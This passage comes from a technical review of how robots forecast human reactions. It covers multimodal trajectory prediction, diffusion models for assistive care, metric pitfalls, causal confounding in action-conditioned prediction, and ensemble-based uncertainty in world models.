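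Including the plan reduced the weighted error from 3.486 to 3.142, or about 10%, on more than eight million pairs of vehicles. This error weights the distance between each of the six most likely candidate paths and the real path by the candidate's probability. The distance from the closest of the six fell by only 3%, from 1.207 to 1.170. The plan therefore seems to have mainly improved the probabilities the network assigned to the candidates, rather than the candidates themselves. Most pairs of vehicles hardly interact, so these averages probably understate the benefit for the pairs that do. The model also can't establish whether one vehicle's movement caused the other's, as Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge.

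A robot that is still choosing an action has only a rough estimate of its own future path. In *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts a mixture of six driving manoeuvres, with the planned path reduced to one position per second. On one set of motorway recordings, the full model had an average error of 1.67, compared with 1.98 for a simpler version without the plan. A likelihood score, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, improved much less, from 3.71 to 3.66 (lower is better). When they added the plan with a standard method of combining inputs, the error was 1.95 and the likelihood score worsened to 3.87, so giving a network the robot's plan doesn't guarantee much better predictions.

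Some systems allow a nearby person's future behavior to depend on what the robot does. *CARE* (2026) cites several, including InteRACT, which predicts a person's intent from the robot's planned actions.

The mixture formula also has limits. For each candidate path, it multiplies a separate probability for each time step, which treats a person's deviations from the path at successive moments as unrelated. It therefore allows someone half a metre to the left of the path to be half a metre to the right a fifth of a second later. Designers also fix the number of candidates in advance, so a reaction that resembles none of them gets almost no probability. Separate forecasts for two people can also place both in the same gap. Tolstaya and colleagues discourage this with a training penalty on likely paths that would put two vehicles in the same place at the same time.

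### Diffusion models

A generative model turns random numbers into a complete forecast, so running it again with new random numbers produces another possible future. Diffusion models do this by removing noise in many small steps. *HHI-Assist* (Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion model for close physical assistance, such as helping someone sit up in bed or stand up from a chair.

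The dataset contains 908 motion-capture clips, nearly all of one person helping another. The pairs copied manoeuvres based on an occupational therapist's demonstrations. The participants were all healthy people aged 21 to 50 from the researchers' laboratory, so the data don't include the movements of people who are weak or in pain. The model receives one second of both people's poses and predicts the next second.

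Write $Y$ for the recorded future poses and $\epsilon$ for random noise. Training mixes them:

$$\tilde{Y}^{t} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, Y + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

In this formula $t$ counts 50 levels of noise rather than moments in time, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise increases. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy poses, the noise level, and the past poses of the caregiver and care receiver, $X_{CG}$ and $X_{CR}$. It learns to estimate the noise by minimising

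$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{Y}^{t}, t \mid X_{CG}, X_{CR}) \big\|^2.$$

To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of the 50 steps. The training loss is also a squared error, but the repeated steps keep the result from being an average pose. When the input is almost all noise, the network's estimate is close to an average of the possible movements. The random starting point then pushes the partly cleaned poses towards one of these movements, and the later steps fill in its details.

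On pairs of people who were not in the training data, the errors one second ahead were as follows, in millimetres per joint:

| Prediction method | Caregiver | Care receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no movement | 123.8 | 95.4 |
| Diffusion, each person separately | 100.1 | 73.9 |
| Diffusion, both people together | 94.0 | 63.2 |

Each person's movement gives information about the other's, especially about the care receiver's. The errors rose to 154.8 and 113.8 millimetres when the task was helping someone up from the floor, which was missing from the training data, but that test used only ten recordings of one pair of people.

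A robot in the caregiver's place could not use this model to compare two ways of lifting, because the model takes past poses as input, not a planned movement. Another experiment gives a rough idea of what a plan might add. Saadatnejad and colleagues shifted the partner's input poses forward by half a second, into the period the network had to predict. The average error in predicting the care receiver's poses fell from 34.3 to 32.5 millimetres, a fairly small gain.

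None of these errors shows whether the model's samples vary as much as real people do. In *Diffusion^2* (2025), a diffusion model for pedestrians, most samples follow the path the person took and a minority go in other directions. The size of that minority could match how often people go those ways, or it could be far too large or too small. A mixture at least gives a probability for each candidate, whereas a robot using a diffusion model usually has to estimate the probabilities by generating many samples and counting them.

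### Random variables inside a world model

World models that make rollouts step by step often put the randomness in their internal state. One widely used design, the recurrent state-space model, combines a deterministic memory $h_t$ with a random latent variable $z_t$, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains. (A latent variable is one that the sensors don't measure directly.) *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the equations for DreamerV3, an agent built on this design:

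$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t),$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the agent's previous action. While the agent is observing, an encoder uses each new observation to determine the distribution of $z_t$. A rollout has no new observations, so the model draws $\hat{z}_t$ from $p$ instead. If one draw corresponds to a pedestrian going left, the memory can carry that choice forward, and the rest of the rollout can stay consistent with it. A mixture with separate deviations at each time step can't do this within a candidate.

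Chaudhry applies a similar design to human bodies. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the poses and penalises the gap between the encoder's distribution for $z_t$ and the one the model would use in a rollout. The network can shrink this gap to zero by ignoring $z_t$, which makes every rollout nearly the same, so Chaudhry stops rewarding reductions below a small threshold. Chaudhry also argues that the random draws keep long rollouts from freezing into a static pose. They may well do that, but continued random movement is not evidence that the model has learned how people's movements vary. The model also does not take robot actions as input.

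Models that forecast pedestrians' paths also use latent variables. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) tests one such model on pedestrians recorded by a mobile robot on a university campus. The model's input includes the robot's path.

### Variation within one person and between people

Suppose people step aside for a robot in half of all encounters. Everyone might do so half the time, or half of people might always do so and the rest never. Any of these models could fit both cases with the same 50% forecast for a stranger. But once the robot has seen a person step aside, the chance that this person will do so again is still 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. Watching a person can reduce the uncertainty when people differ, so these differences are worth estimating during an encounter.

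In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) built an estimator that takes about two seconds of pedestrians' movements and the robot's own state, and outputs the probability that each pedestrian is reacting to the robot. Reactivity is a yes-or-no variable, so an output of 0.5 means that the pedestrian is estimated to be equally likely to be reacting or not, rather than that they will give way halfway.

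The comparison method, which needs to know the person's goal, uses Bayes' rule to infer from their movements whether they are trying only to reach that goal or also to keep clear of the robot. In simulation, where each pedestrian's true type was known, the new estimator was right 84.8% of the time and the Bayesian one 72.2%. When each simulated pedestrian had a 5% chance of switching type at every quarter-second step, the new estimator's accuracy was only 77.1%, because a person's earlier movements may reflect a type they no longer have.

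Santjoko and colleagues also trained and tested a version on recordings of real pedestrians near a moving robot, 59 of whom avoided it while 149 took no notice. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, was 73.0%, and guessing would give 50%. The Bayesian method scored 68.8%, even though it had the advantage of receiving each person's final position as the goal. The test set held only 30% of the pedestrians, including about 18 who avoided the robot, so a different result for one of those 18 could shift the score by nearly three points.

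The robot uses the estimates to move between a cautious policy and a more assertive one. In simulated crowds where some pedestrians reacted and others didn't, replacing the Bayesian estimates with the new ones reduced collisions from 6.56% to 4.85% of episodes and slightly shortened the robot's path. Relying on people's cooperation still led to more collisions than always assuming nobody would react, a policy that collided in only 1.8% of episodes but averaged paths of 16.1 metres instead of 13.6. Santjoko and colleagues supplied the correct labels in trials with a physical robot, so they have not yet tested the estimator while it controls a robot among real people.

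### How best-of-several scores mislead

A forecast with several outcomes needs a different score from a single guess. *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft paths, explains the usual choice. An ordinary distance error penalises a model for covering several possible turns, even if one of its predictions is nearly perfect. Researchers therefore often generate $K$ paths and count only the closest:

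$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| \hat{s}^{(k)}_t - s_t \big\|.$$

This selection shows whether the model can produce something like the real outcome, but not whether a robot could have identified that path in advance. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) applies the same selection to 500 rollouts of DreamerV3 and calls it an oracle.

A model can do well on this score without learning anything about people. In a hall four metres wide, 20 guesses spaced 20 centimetres apart include one within 10 centimetres of the person's sideways position, whatever the person does. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that the error can become deceptively low as the number of samples grows. Some studies of body movement also report diversity, which *A Spatio-temporal Continuous Network for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction*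 (2025) defines as the average distance between pairs of samples. This measure doesn't compare the samples with the real movement, so implausible poses can raise it.

Probabilities have no effect on the best-of-several score. Suppose 60% of people step one metre left and 40% step one metre right, about the same split as in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment. Three forecasts that list both positions, but with different probabilities, have these average scores (lower is better):

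| Forecast | Closest of two (m) | Weighted by probability (m) | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% left, 40% right | 0 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 99% left, 1% right | 0 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| 1% left, 99% right | 0 | 1.20 | 2.77 |

The closest-of-two error gives all three forecasts a perfect score, including the one that is almost completely wrong about which way people go. The weighted error separates them but scores the overconfident forecast better than the accurate one. Tolstaya and colleagues measured their 10% improvement with this kind of error, so it is good evidence that the plan helps to predict the other vehicle, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities are right. The last column is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the side the person took. Only this score is best when the forecast gives the true probabilities. *The Trajectron* (2018)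 calculated a similar score for a generative model by fitting a smooth density to 2,000 sampled paths.

Developers can also tune which paths they report. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, took one trained traffic model and chose its six reported paths in two ways. Choosing paths to minimise distance gave a best-of-six error of 1.03 metres at the end of the forecast, but a score of only 0.16 on a benchmark that rewards covering distinct outcomes. Choosing them for coverage raised the score to 0.50 and the error to 1.33 metres, although the predicted distribution was the same. Spreading the paths out doesn't always reduce best-of-six error. If nearly everyone goes left, placing several guesses close together on the left can reduce it more than covering the right.

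Knoche and colleagues also compared training methods. A model trained by adjusting only the closest candidate path, as Tolstaya and colleagues' was, had the lowest distance error when they scored its six paths directly. But when they chose the paths from each model's full distribution, a model trained on the likelihood of the whole mixture did better on every score, so adjusting only the closest path had produced a worse description of the possibilities.

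### How rare reactions disappear

Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred stumbles into the robot's path. Even if a generative model gives this the right probability, 20 samples will contain no stumble 82% of the time, because $0.99^{20} = 0.82$. The robot needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of generative models, noting that unlikely paths may still be important. A mixture can list the stumble as a candidate with probability 0.01, but a planner that keeps only the six most likely candidates may discard it.

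The loss barely changes average scores. A three-metre error in 1% of encounters adds only three centimetres to a model's mean error. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore also counts how often the error exceeds a threshold, and finds that differences between models are clearer in these large errors than in the average.

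Drawing more samples can't recover a reaction that the model never learned. *SAIL* (2026) reports that vehicle forecasts become significantly less accurate in rare, safety-critical situations because such data is scarce. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) addresses this scarcity by training on paths from real road crashes. Researchers can't stage accidents with patients to get comparable data. If no training clip shows a patient's knees giving way during a lift, a model may generate thousands of futures, all showing the patient standing up safely.

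## Does the model predict what the robot causes?

A model that takes the robot's planned action as an input can still be wrong about what that action would do. It learns from recordings in which somebody chose each action for a reason, often one related to the person whose reaction the model has to predict. Jiang and Wang give an example from negotiation. If people tend to concede a point when they already expect a deal, a model trained on recorded conversations learns that agreement follows concessions, whether or not a concession would help in a different situation.

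### Observed and assigned actions

Let $h$ be the history, $a$ an action and $Y$ the person's response. $P(Y \mid h, a)$ is the probability of that response in recorded encounters with history $h$ in which the robot did $a$. $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ is its probability if the robot does $a$ in every encounter with that history, regardless of anyone's reasons for choosing it. A model trained on recordings estimates $P(Y \mid h, a)$, but a planner needs $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ to compare actions.

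Suppose a robot and a pedestrian reach a doorway at the same moment. Half of pedestrians yield whatever the robot does, and the other half never yield. A human operator drove the robot while it recorded its training data. The operator could usually tell from people's faces who would yield, and drove ahead in 90% of encounters with yielders but only 10% of encounters with the others. The robot recorded positions and no faces, so both kinds of people look the same in its data. In 1,000 encounters:

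| | Operator drove ahead | Operator waited |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 450 | 50 |
| Person doesn't yield | 50 | 450 |

The model learns that people yield 90% of the time when the robot goes first (450 out of 500). But a robot that always goes first meets both kinds of people equally often, so only 50% yield to it. Both probabilities are averages over the hidden kind of person, $u$:

$$P(Y \mid h, a) = \sum_u P(Y \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h, a),$$
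$$P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h).$$

They differ only in the last factor. In the recordings, 90% of the people the operator drove ahead of were yielders, compared with 50% of pedestrians in general. A variable like $u$, which affects both the choice of action and the response, is called a confounder.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. On new recordings by the same operator, the model is calibrated: its 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.09, better than the 0.25 of a model that ignores the action and always predicts 50%. Once the robot always goes first, the first model's score rises to 0.41, while the second's stays at 0.25. Tolstaya and colleagues' interactivity score, which compares forecasts made with and without the robot's plan, would also be misleading here. Nobody at the doorway reacts to the robot, but the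 score would be 0.37, nearly twice that for the corridor, where people did react.

Recording more encounters in the same way would only make the model more certain of 90%. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of error to any information that the policy used to choose an action and the model does not receive. In the paper's example, an agent walks into a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and either hugs it or runs away. Hugging earns 1 point with the teddy and loses half a point with the grizzly, so hugging whichever bear appears is worth 0.25 on average. Running away earns nothing. In the past, the agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. A model that receives the actions but not the kind of bear therefore values "visit the forest, then hug" at close to 1. The agent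 then goes to the forest, which is worth 0.5 at most, instead of staying home, which would have earned 0.6.

Getting even that 0.5 requires looking at the bear before deciding. Likewise, 50% is the right forecast for a robot that can't see faces, but a robot with a better camera could see when the person is about to yield and go first only then.

The same confusion can affect a robot's beliefs during a rollout. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes agents that mistake their own actions for evidence about the task. If the doorway robot decides to go first and then treats that decision as evidence, it becomes 90% sure that the person is a yielder, even though the decision reveals nothing about them.

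Predicting actions and outcomes together isn't enough to identify what the robot causes either. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows that even a perfectly learned joint distribution of futures and actions gives only the conditional distribution $P(Y \mid h, a)$, and only for actions that occur in the data. Interpreting this conditional distribution as the effect of an action requires further assumptions.

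### Interventional behavior prediction

The doorway error depends on a hidden trait of the person, but a forecast can also go wrong without a hidden trait if the model receives the robot's whole future path at once. In recorded traffic, a driver who accelerates through a junction often does so because the other car was already slowing down. The later part of the first driver's path is then evidence about what the other driver did earlier. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a model trained this way predicts how people would act if they knew the robot's plan in advance. It is therefore overconfident about the robot's influence on them.

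Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from a collision point. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead it accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. They calculated the conditional forecast from simulated encounters in which both cars followed a standard model of human driving. In that forecast, given the robot's aggressive path, the human always yields and the cars never collide. They then made the robot follow that path in 10,000 simulated trials. Some human drivers didn't yield, and those who did began braking much later than forecast.

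Tang and colleagues propose training models to predict behaviour under $\mathrm{do}(\text{plan})$ instead, a task they call interventional behavior prediction. One way is to give the network the robot's plan step by step, so that the forecast for each moment depends only on what the robot has done by then. Another is to train a joint model of how the robot and the people around it move, then fix the robot's path when making forecasts.

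Their test checks whether a forecast for the near future depends on the later part of the robot's plan, which it shouldn't. They divide the plan into $n$ segments and let $\nu(S)$ be the accuracy of the model when it receives the true segments in the set $S$ and randomly sampled substitutes for the rest. The contribution of segment $i$ is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the gain from adding the segment to every possible set of the others:

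$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\Big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all segments.

They applied the test to Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, on real driving data. The model predicted six seconds of movement, and they measured how much each two-second segment of the plan improved its forecast of the first two seconds. They also built a masked version by removing the connection that gave the network a summary of the whole plan at the start. The first three columns of numbers are reductions in the error at the two-second mark, in metres, and the last is a likelihood score for the whole forecast (lower is better):

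| Version | Plan, 0–2 s | Plan, 2–4 s | Plan, 4–6 s | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | – | – | 1.86 |
| Plan, original network | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 1.61 |
| Plan, masked network | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.77 |

In the original network, about 40% of the improvement came from robot movements that had not yet happened. The effects are small on average and vary widely between cases, probably because most vehicles in the data hardly interact. Masking made little difference to the distance errors but removed nearly two thirds of the gain in likelihood. A benchmark that ranked models by likelihood would therefore place the original network above the masked one. Tang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should compare accuracy only among models in which later segments contribute almost nothing.

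*MotionLM* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a different traffic model. The model's main accuracy score improved by 3.7% when it received another vehicle's path step by step, and by 8.2% when it received the full path at once. The paper attributes much of the extra gain to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. For example, when one car is stopped behind another in the recordings, the rear car moves off because the front car has moved. A model that receives the rear car's full path may instead predict that driving the rear car forward will make the front car move. A self-driving car that acted on this prediction would run into the car in front.

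Passing Tang and colleagues' test is necessary but not enough to show that a model predicts what the robot causes. The doorway model would pass because it receives a single action, with no later part to leak, yet its forecast is 40 points too high. *MotionLM* acknowledges that hidden confounders can remain in a step-by-step model. Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether masking improves the network's predictions of how real drivers react to a new plan, which would have required trials on the road.

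### When a conditional model is enough

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that the observed and interventional predictions are equal under four conditions. The first two are usually reasonable for a robot: the recorded action has the same consequences as the same action chosen by a planner, and setting the action changes nothing else about how the world works. The third is that the data include the action for the history in question. The fourth is that, once the history is known, the choice of action gives no further information about how the person would respond. Then $P(u \mid h, a) = P(u \mid h)$, and the two formulas for the doorway give the same prediction.

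The proof doesn't require the robot to identify what kind of person it has met. If the operator had also been unable to read faces, people's willingness to yield would still have been hidden, but the recordings would have given the correct 50%. Uncertainty about people causes confounding only when whoever chose the actions had information that the model lacks.

When a robot learns from its own logs, developers can avoid confounding by recording everything the robot senses and giving all of it to the model, because the policy can use nothing else. Rezende and colleagues point out that leaving camera images out of the model for speed, when the policy uses them, creates a confounder. Random actions avoid the problem altogether. In Erickson and colleagues' simulated dressing trials, the robot moved at random, so its actions did not depend on where the sleeve was about to catch. Soh and colleagues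 likewise assigned people at random to see the robot succeed or fail.

Careful operators make it harder to meet the requirement that the data cover the action, because they rarely drive the robot inconsiderately. Even if the doorway robot had recorded faces, which would remove the confounding, only 50 of the 1,000 encounters would show what happens when it drives ahead of someone who doesn't yield. If the operator had done this 1% of the time instead of 10%, only five would.

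When coverage is poor, a model may ignore the action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to push a block. In the expert recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on these recordings can predict their outcomes well by always predicting movement towards the block, whatever action it receives as input. It then fails when the task is to avoid the block, even though the training data include all the individual positions and movements. This is the opposite of the doorway error, in which the model exaggerated the effect of the action.

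Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a related fault in models of robot arms. On 484 action sequences that failed when carried out, a model trained further on its original data still predicted success 80% of the time. The researchers then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, carried them out, and added the results to the training data. This reduced the false predictions of success to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the run they report in most detail, wrong predictions of failure on successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the change came from predicting failure more often overall. This repair was possible because a robot arm can repeat failures such as dropping a cup as often as researchers like. The equivalent for the doorway would be to drive the robot ahead of people who have shown that they won't yield.

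Even a correct $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$ doesn't determine how many people one action would harm who would have been fine under another. Suppose going first startles 20% of people and waiting also startles 20%. If these are the same people, changing from waiting to going first harms nobody. If they are entirely different people, the change startles 20% who would otherwise have been fine. Yang and colleagues show that recorded outcomes can't distinguish these cases, because each person experiences only one of the actions. Randomising the actions doesn't remove this limit. A robot can learn the average effect of an action from data, but estimating the effect on a particular person also requires assumptions about how that person's two possible reactions are related.

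### Causal estimates for mobile robots

Researchers have begun to estimate effects of this kind for robots that move among people, though mostly in simulation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (Baldo, Castri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a robot should flash a light to ask people to make way. A simulated robot made 100 trips through a T-shaped corridor with five simulated pedestrians, and 29 of the trips also had suitcases on the floor. When the gap ahead was too narrow, the robot flashed its light with a probability of 65%. It never flashed the light otherwise.

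The robot reached its goal in time on 63% of trips with the signal and 84% without, which makes the signal look harmful by 21 percentage points. But suitcases both narrow the gap, which prompts the signal, and block the way, and no signal will move them. Separating the trips gives a different result:

| | With signal | Without signal |
|---|---|---|
| No suitcases | 19 of 19 | 51 of 52 |
| Suitcases | 5 of 19 | 1 of 10 |

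The signal did slightly better in both rows. Weighting each difference by how often the situation occurs gives $0.71 \times 0.02 + 0.29 \times 0.16 = 0.06$, an estimated benefit of 6 points.

The reversal clearly demonstrates confounding, but the 6-point estimate is weak evidence that the signal works. Most of the estimate comes from comparing 5 successes in 19 trips with 1 in 10. If the signal made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to it about 30% of the time. Two more successes among those ten trips would have reduced the estimate to about zero. The robot also waited about five seconds after signalling, so the estimate combines the effects of the signal and the pause. Baldo and colleagues' main analysis assumes that crowding before the signal has no direct effect on crowding afterwards, which seems unlikely. Dropping that assumption raises the estimate to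 11 points. The simulated pedestrians always obeyed the light, so the study shows how to estimate an effect but not how large it would be with real people.

*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) compares conditional and do-based predictions. The robot learns a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and uses it to plan routes. Unexpected obstacles slow the robot and increase its battery use, so they confound the relation between speed and battery use. The conditional prediction weights the obstacles by how often they occur at a given speed, $P(O \mid S)$, while the do-based prediction uses their overall frequency, $P(O)$. The do-based prediction had the lower average error at every obstacle probability tested, from 10% to 50%, with 50 simulated trips at each.

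That test measured battery use, not effects on people. Castri and colleagues also ran the robot among 20 volunteers acting out a poster session and a buffet. It reached all of its waypoints by going around the crowds, while a shortest-path planner reached about a third. But that planner had no forecast of crowding, so the trial doesn't show that causal predictions are better than conditional ones. In the learned graph, time and place determine how crowded an area is, and crowding slows the robot, but no arrow leads from the robot's behaviour to the people.

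In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) model how competent a robot seems to someone following it. They drew the causal graph by hand and estimated its probabilities from 2,964 ratings by 60 people in virtual reality, which took months to collect. When the model predicts a low rating, it searches for the smallest change in the robot's motion that should lead to a high one. Eighty people then watched videos of the original and altered motions online. The average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 on a five-point scale where the model had correctly predicted a low rating, and from 2.69 to 3.42 where it had predicted one incorrectly.

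Because the researchers set the robot's motion in these videos, the results are evidence about the effect of changing it, at least on viewers. They are weaker evidence for the causal model, because the altered motions generally headed more directly for the goal and the study had no comparison with a robot that always does that. The researchers couldn't predict how the follower would have reacted, so they left the follower's movements unchanged, and viewers sometimes saw the robot leaving the person behind. Diehl and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving walls and other pedestrians out of the graph breaks the assumption of no hidden confounders. In one of the 20 scenes, the model sent the robot towards a wall. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) later used a reduced version of the model on a physical robot, but removed the variables about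 people because the task involved no interaction with them.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) recommends supporting claims about untried actions with simulation, controlled experiments or natural experiments, and stating the causal assumptions explicitly. The most direct way to remove confounding is to choose actions at random. If a coin toss decides whether the doorway robot goes first, the choice can't depend on the person's face. But estimating the 50% chance that the person yields to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 encounters in which the robot goes first, and in about 190 of them the person won't yield. A safety operator can stop the robot in time, but researchers must keep those encounters in the data under the action assigned by the coin toss, because dropping them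 would let the operator's judgement confound the estimate.

Researchers can limit the risk by randomising only between actions that are acceptable anyway, but this leaves the dangerous actions untested. Consent is also difficult to get in public. In Jiang and Wang's proposed negotiation experiment, participants learn about both possible messages before a coin toss picks one, but a robot in a public corridor can't brief everyone who walks past. Laboratory researchers can brief their participants, but these are not the same people a robot would meet in the corridor. For *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), researchers set a robot's speed to 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second and asked 32 volunteers how comfortable they felt. Twenty were already familiar with mobile robots, and the researchers expected the group to be biased in the robot's favour.

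Adjustment, the method Baldo and colleagues used for the suitcases, needs no risky trials. It compares actions among similar cases and then averages the results according to how common each kind of case is, but someone must have measured the confounder. *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023) suggests that a team with extra sensors could survey a site before the robot works there alone, but tests the idea only on a small grid world in which a magnet interferes with the robot. For people, the extra sensors might have to record faces and gaze, which would reduce their privacy. However much the team records, the data can't rule out that the operator was responding to something else.

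In a simulator, researchers can try any action repeatedly without hurting anyone, but the simulated person reacts according to a rule that programmers wrote or fitted to recordings. A simulated pedestrian fitted to the doorway recordings would yield 90% of the time when the robot goes first, reproducing the original error. Castri and colleagues keep the causal graph learned in simulation and refit only its probabilities, using two minutes of real observations per scenario instead of the two hours or so they estimate they would need to learn everything from real data. Refitting can correct the model's estimate of how crowded a place is at a given time, but it can't add an arrow from the robot to the people around it if the graph lacks one.

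## How can a model tell that it does not know?

A model trained only on recordings of safe lifts will predict a safe lift even for a patient who is about to fall. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should warn the robot that this patient is unlike the people in the training data. Such estimates are difficult to make because they concern cases for which the model has no examples.

### Disagreement between models

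A widely used method is to train an ensemble of models and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains why this works. The models start from different random parameters and are trained on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ for inputs outside the training data. The predictions converge once the models are trained on data about those inputs.

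Suppose five models predict how far a pedestrian will step aside. For an adult walking steadily, they predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 metres, a standard deviation of about 0.01. For someone on crutches, a case missing from the data, they predict −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, a standard deviation of 0.37. This spread between the models' mean predictions is the epistemic term in the variance decomposition.

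Developers can use disagreement between models to decide which rollouts to trust during training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cuts a rollout short when the model's uncertainty becomes too high. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) excludes unreliable rollouts from policy training, but also rewards the agent for exploring where the models disagree, so that it collects useful data. That reward would be risky near people, because it would attract the robot to those whose reactions it predicts worst.

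### The Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used disagreement to train walking robots entirely from recorded data. Their model receives the last 32 measurements of the robot's body, such as joint angles and velocities. A shared recurrent network summarises them, and five small output networks, called heads, each predict the next measurement. The policy then practises in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, with the reward

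$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ is the disagreement between the heads, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The choice of $\lambda$ can change which action is best. Suppose a fast path has a reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.4, a slow path has 0.8 and 0.1, and standing still has 0.65 and 0. (These numbers are invented.)

| $\lambda$ | Fast path | Slow path | Standing still |
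|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.65** |

Li and colleagues' robots behaved in much the same way. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in rollouts by exploiting the model's errors, but the robots fell or collided when tested. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robots mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. They walked stably with $\lambda$ at 1.

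On a real four-legged robot, a policy trained with 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real steps scored 0.91 on a normalised scale. The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained in a conventional simulator scored 0.88. Raising the share of real data to 60% lowered the score to 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of risky but informative events, such as failures, in the real recordings. Recordings of careful operators around people also lack such events. The experiments involved no people, so although they show that disagreement can help a robot to walk, they do not show that it identifies unfamiliar human reactions.

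Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on ten recorded 20-second episodes. The disagreement ranked errors well. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90, where 1 would mean that higher disagreement always went with a larger error. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for bell-shaped errors, the true value would lie within that distance of the prediction about 68% of the time. At 100 steps, it did so only 4.6% of the time.

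Part of the problem is that the released code averages the five heads' predictions at each step of a rollout and feeds the average back to all of them. If two heads predict that the robot is leaning left and three that it is leaning right, all five start the next step from the same averaged posture. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only one step of disagreement. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%.

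Even after a single step, the spread needed to be 6.6 times larger. The heads share 89% of their parameters, so they also share many errors. To measure the effect of this sharing, Singh trained three independent networks. On 20 held-out trajectories, their coverage at 100 steps was 48%, compared with 42% for five heads on a shared network, so independence helped but coverage remained low.

Raising $\lambda$ can compensate only for a constant error of scale, but the correction needed for the released model grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. Using a different correction for each horizon brought the model's coverage to within ten points of 68%. However, two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes at 100 steps, instead of 95%, because large errors, which matter most around people, were more common than in a normal distribution.

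Singh also found a fault in the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Each head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The training code draws a random value from that bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the true value $y$. On average the penalty is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma=0$, however noisy the data are. Li and colleagues had interpreted the model's low $\sigma$ as a sign that the robot's movements vary little, but this loss would push it towards zero anyway. The fault did not affect their policies, which use only the disagreement. In a model of pedestrians, the same loss would suppress the variation between people that the model needs to represent.

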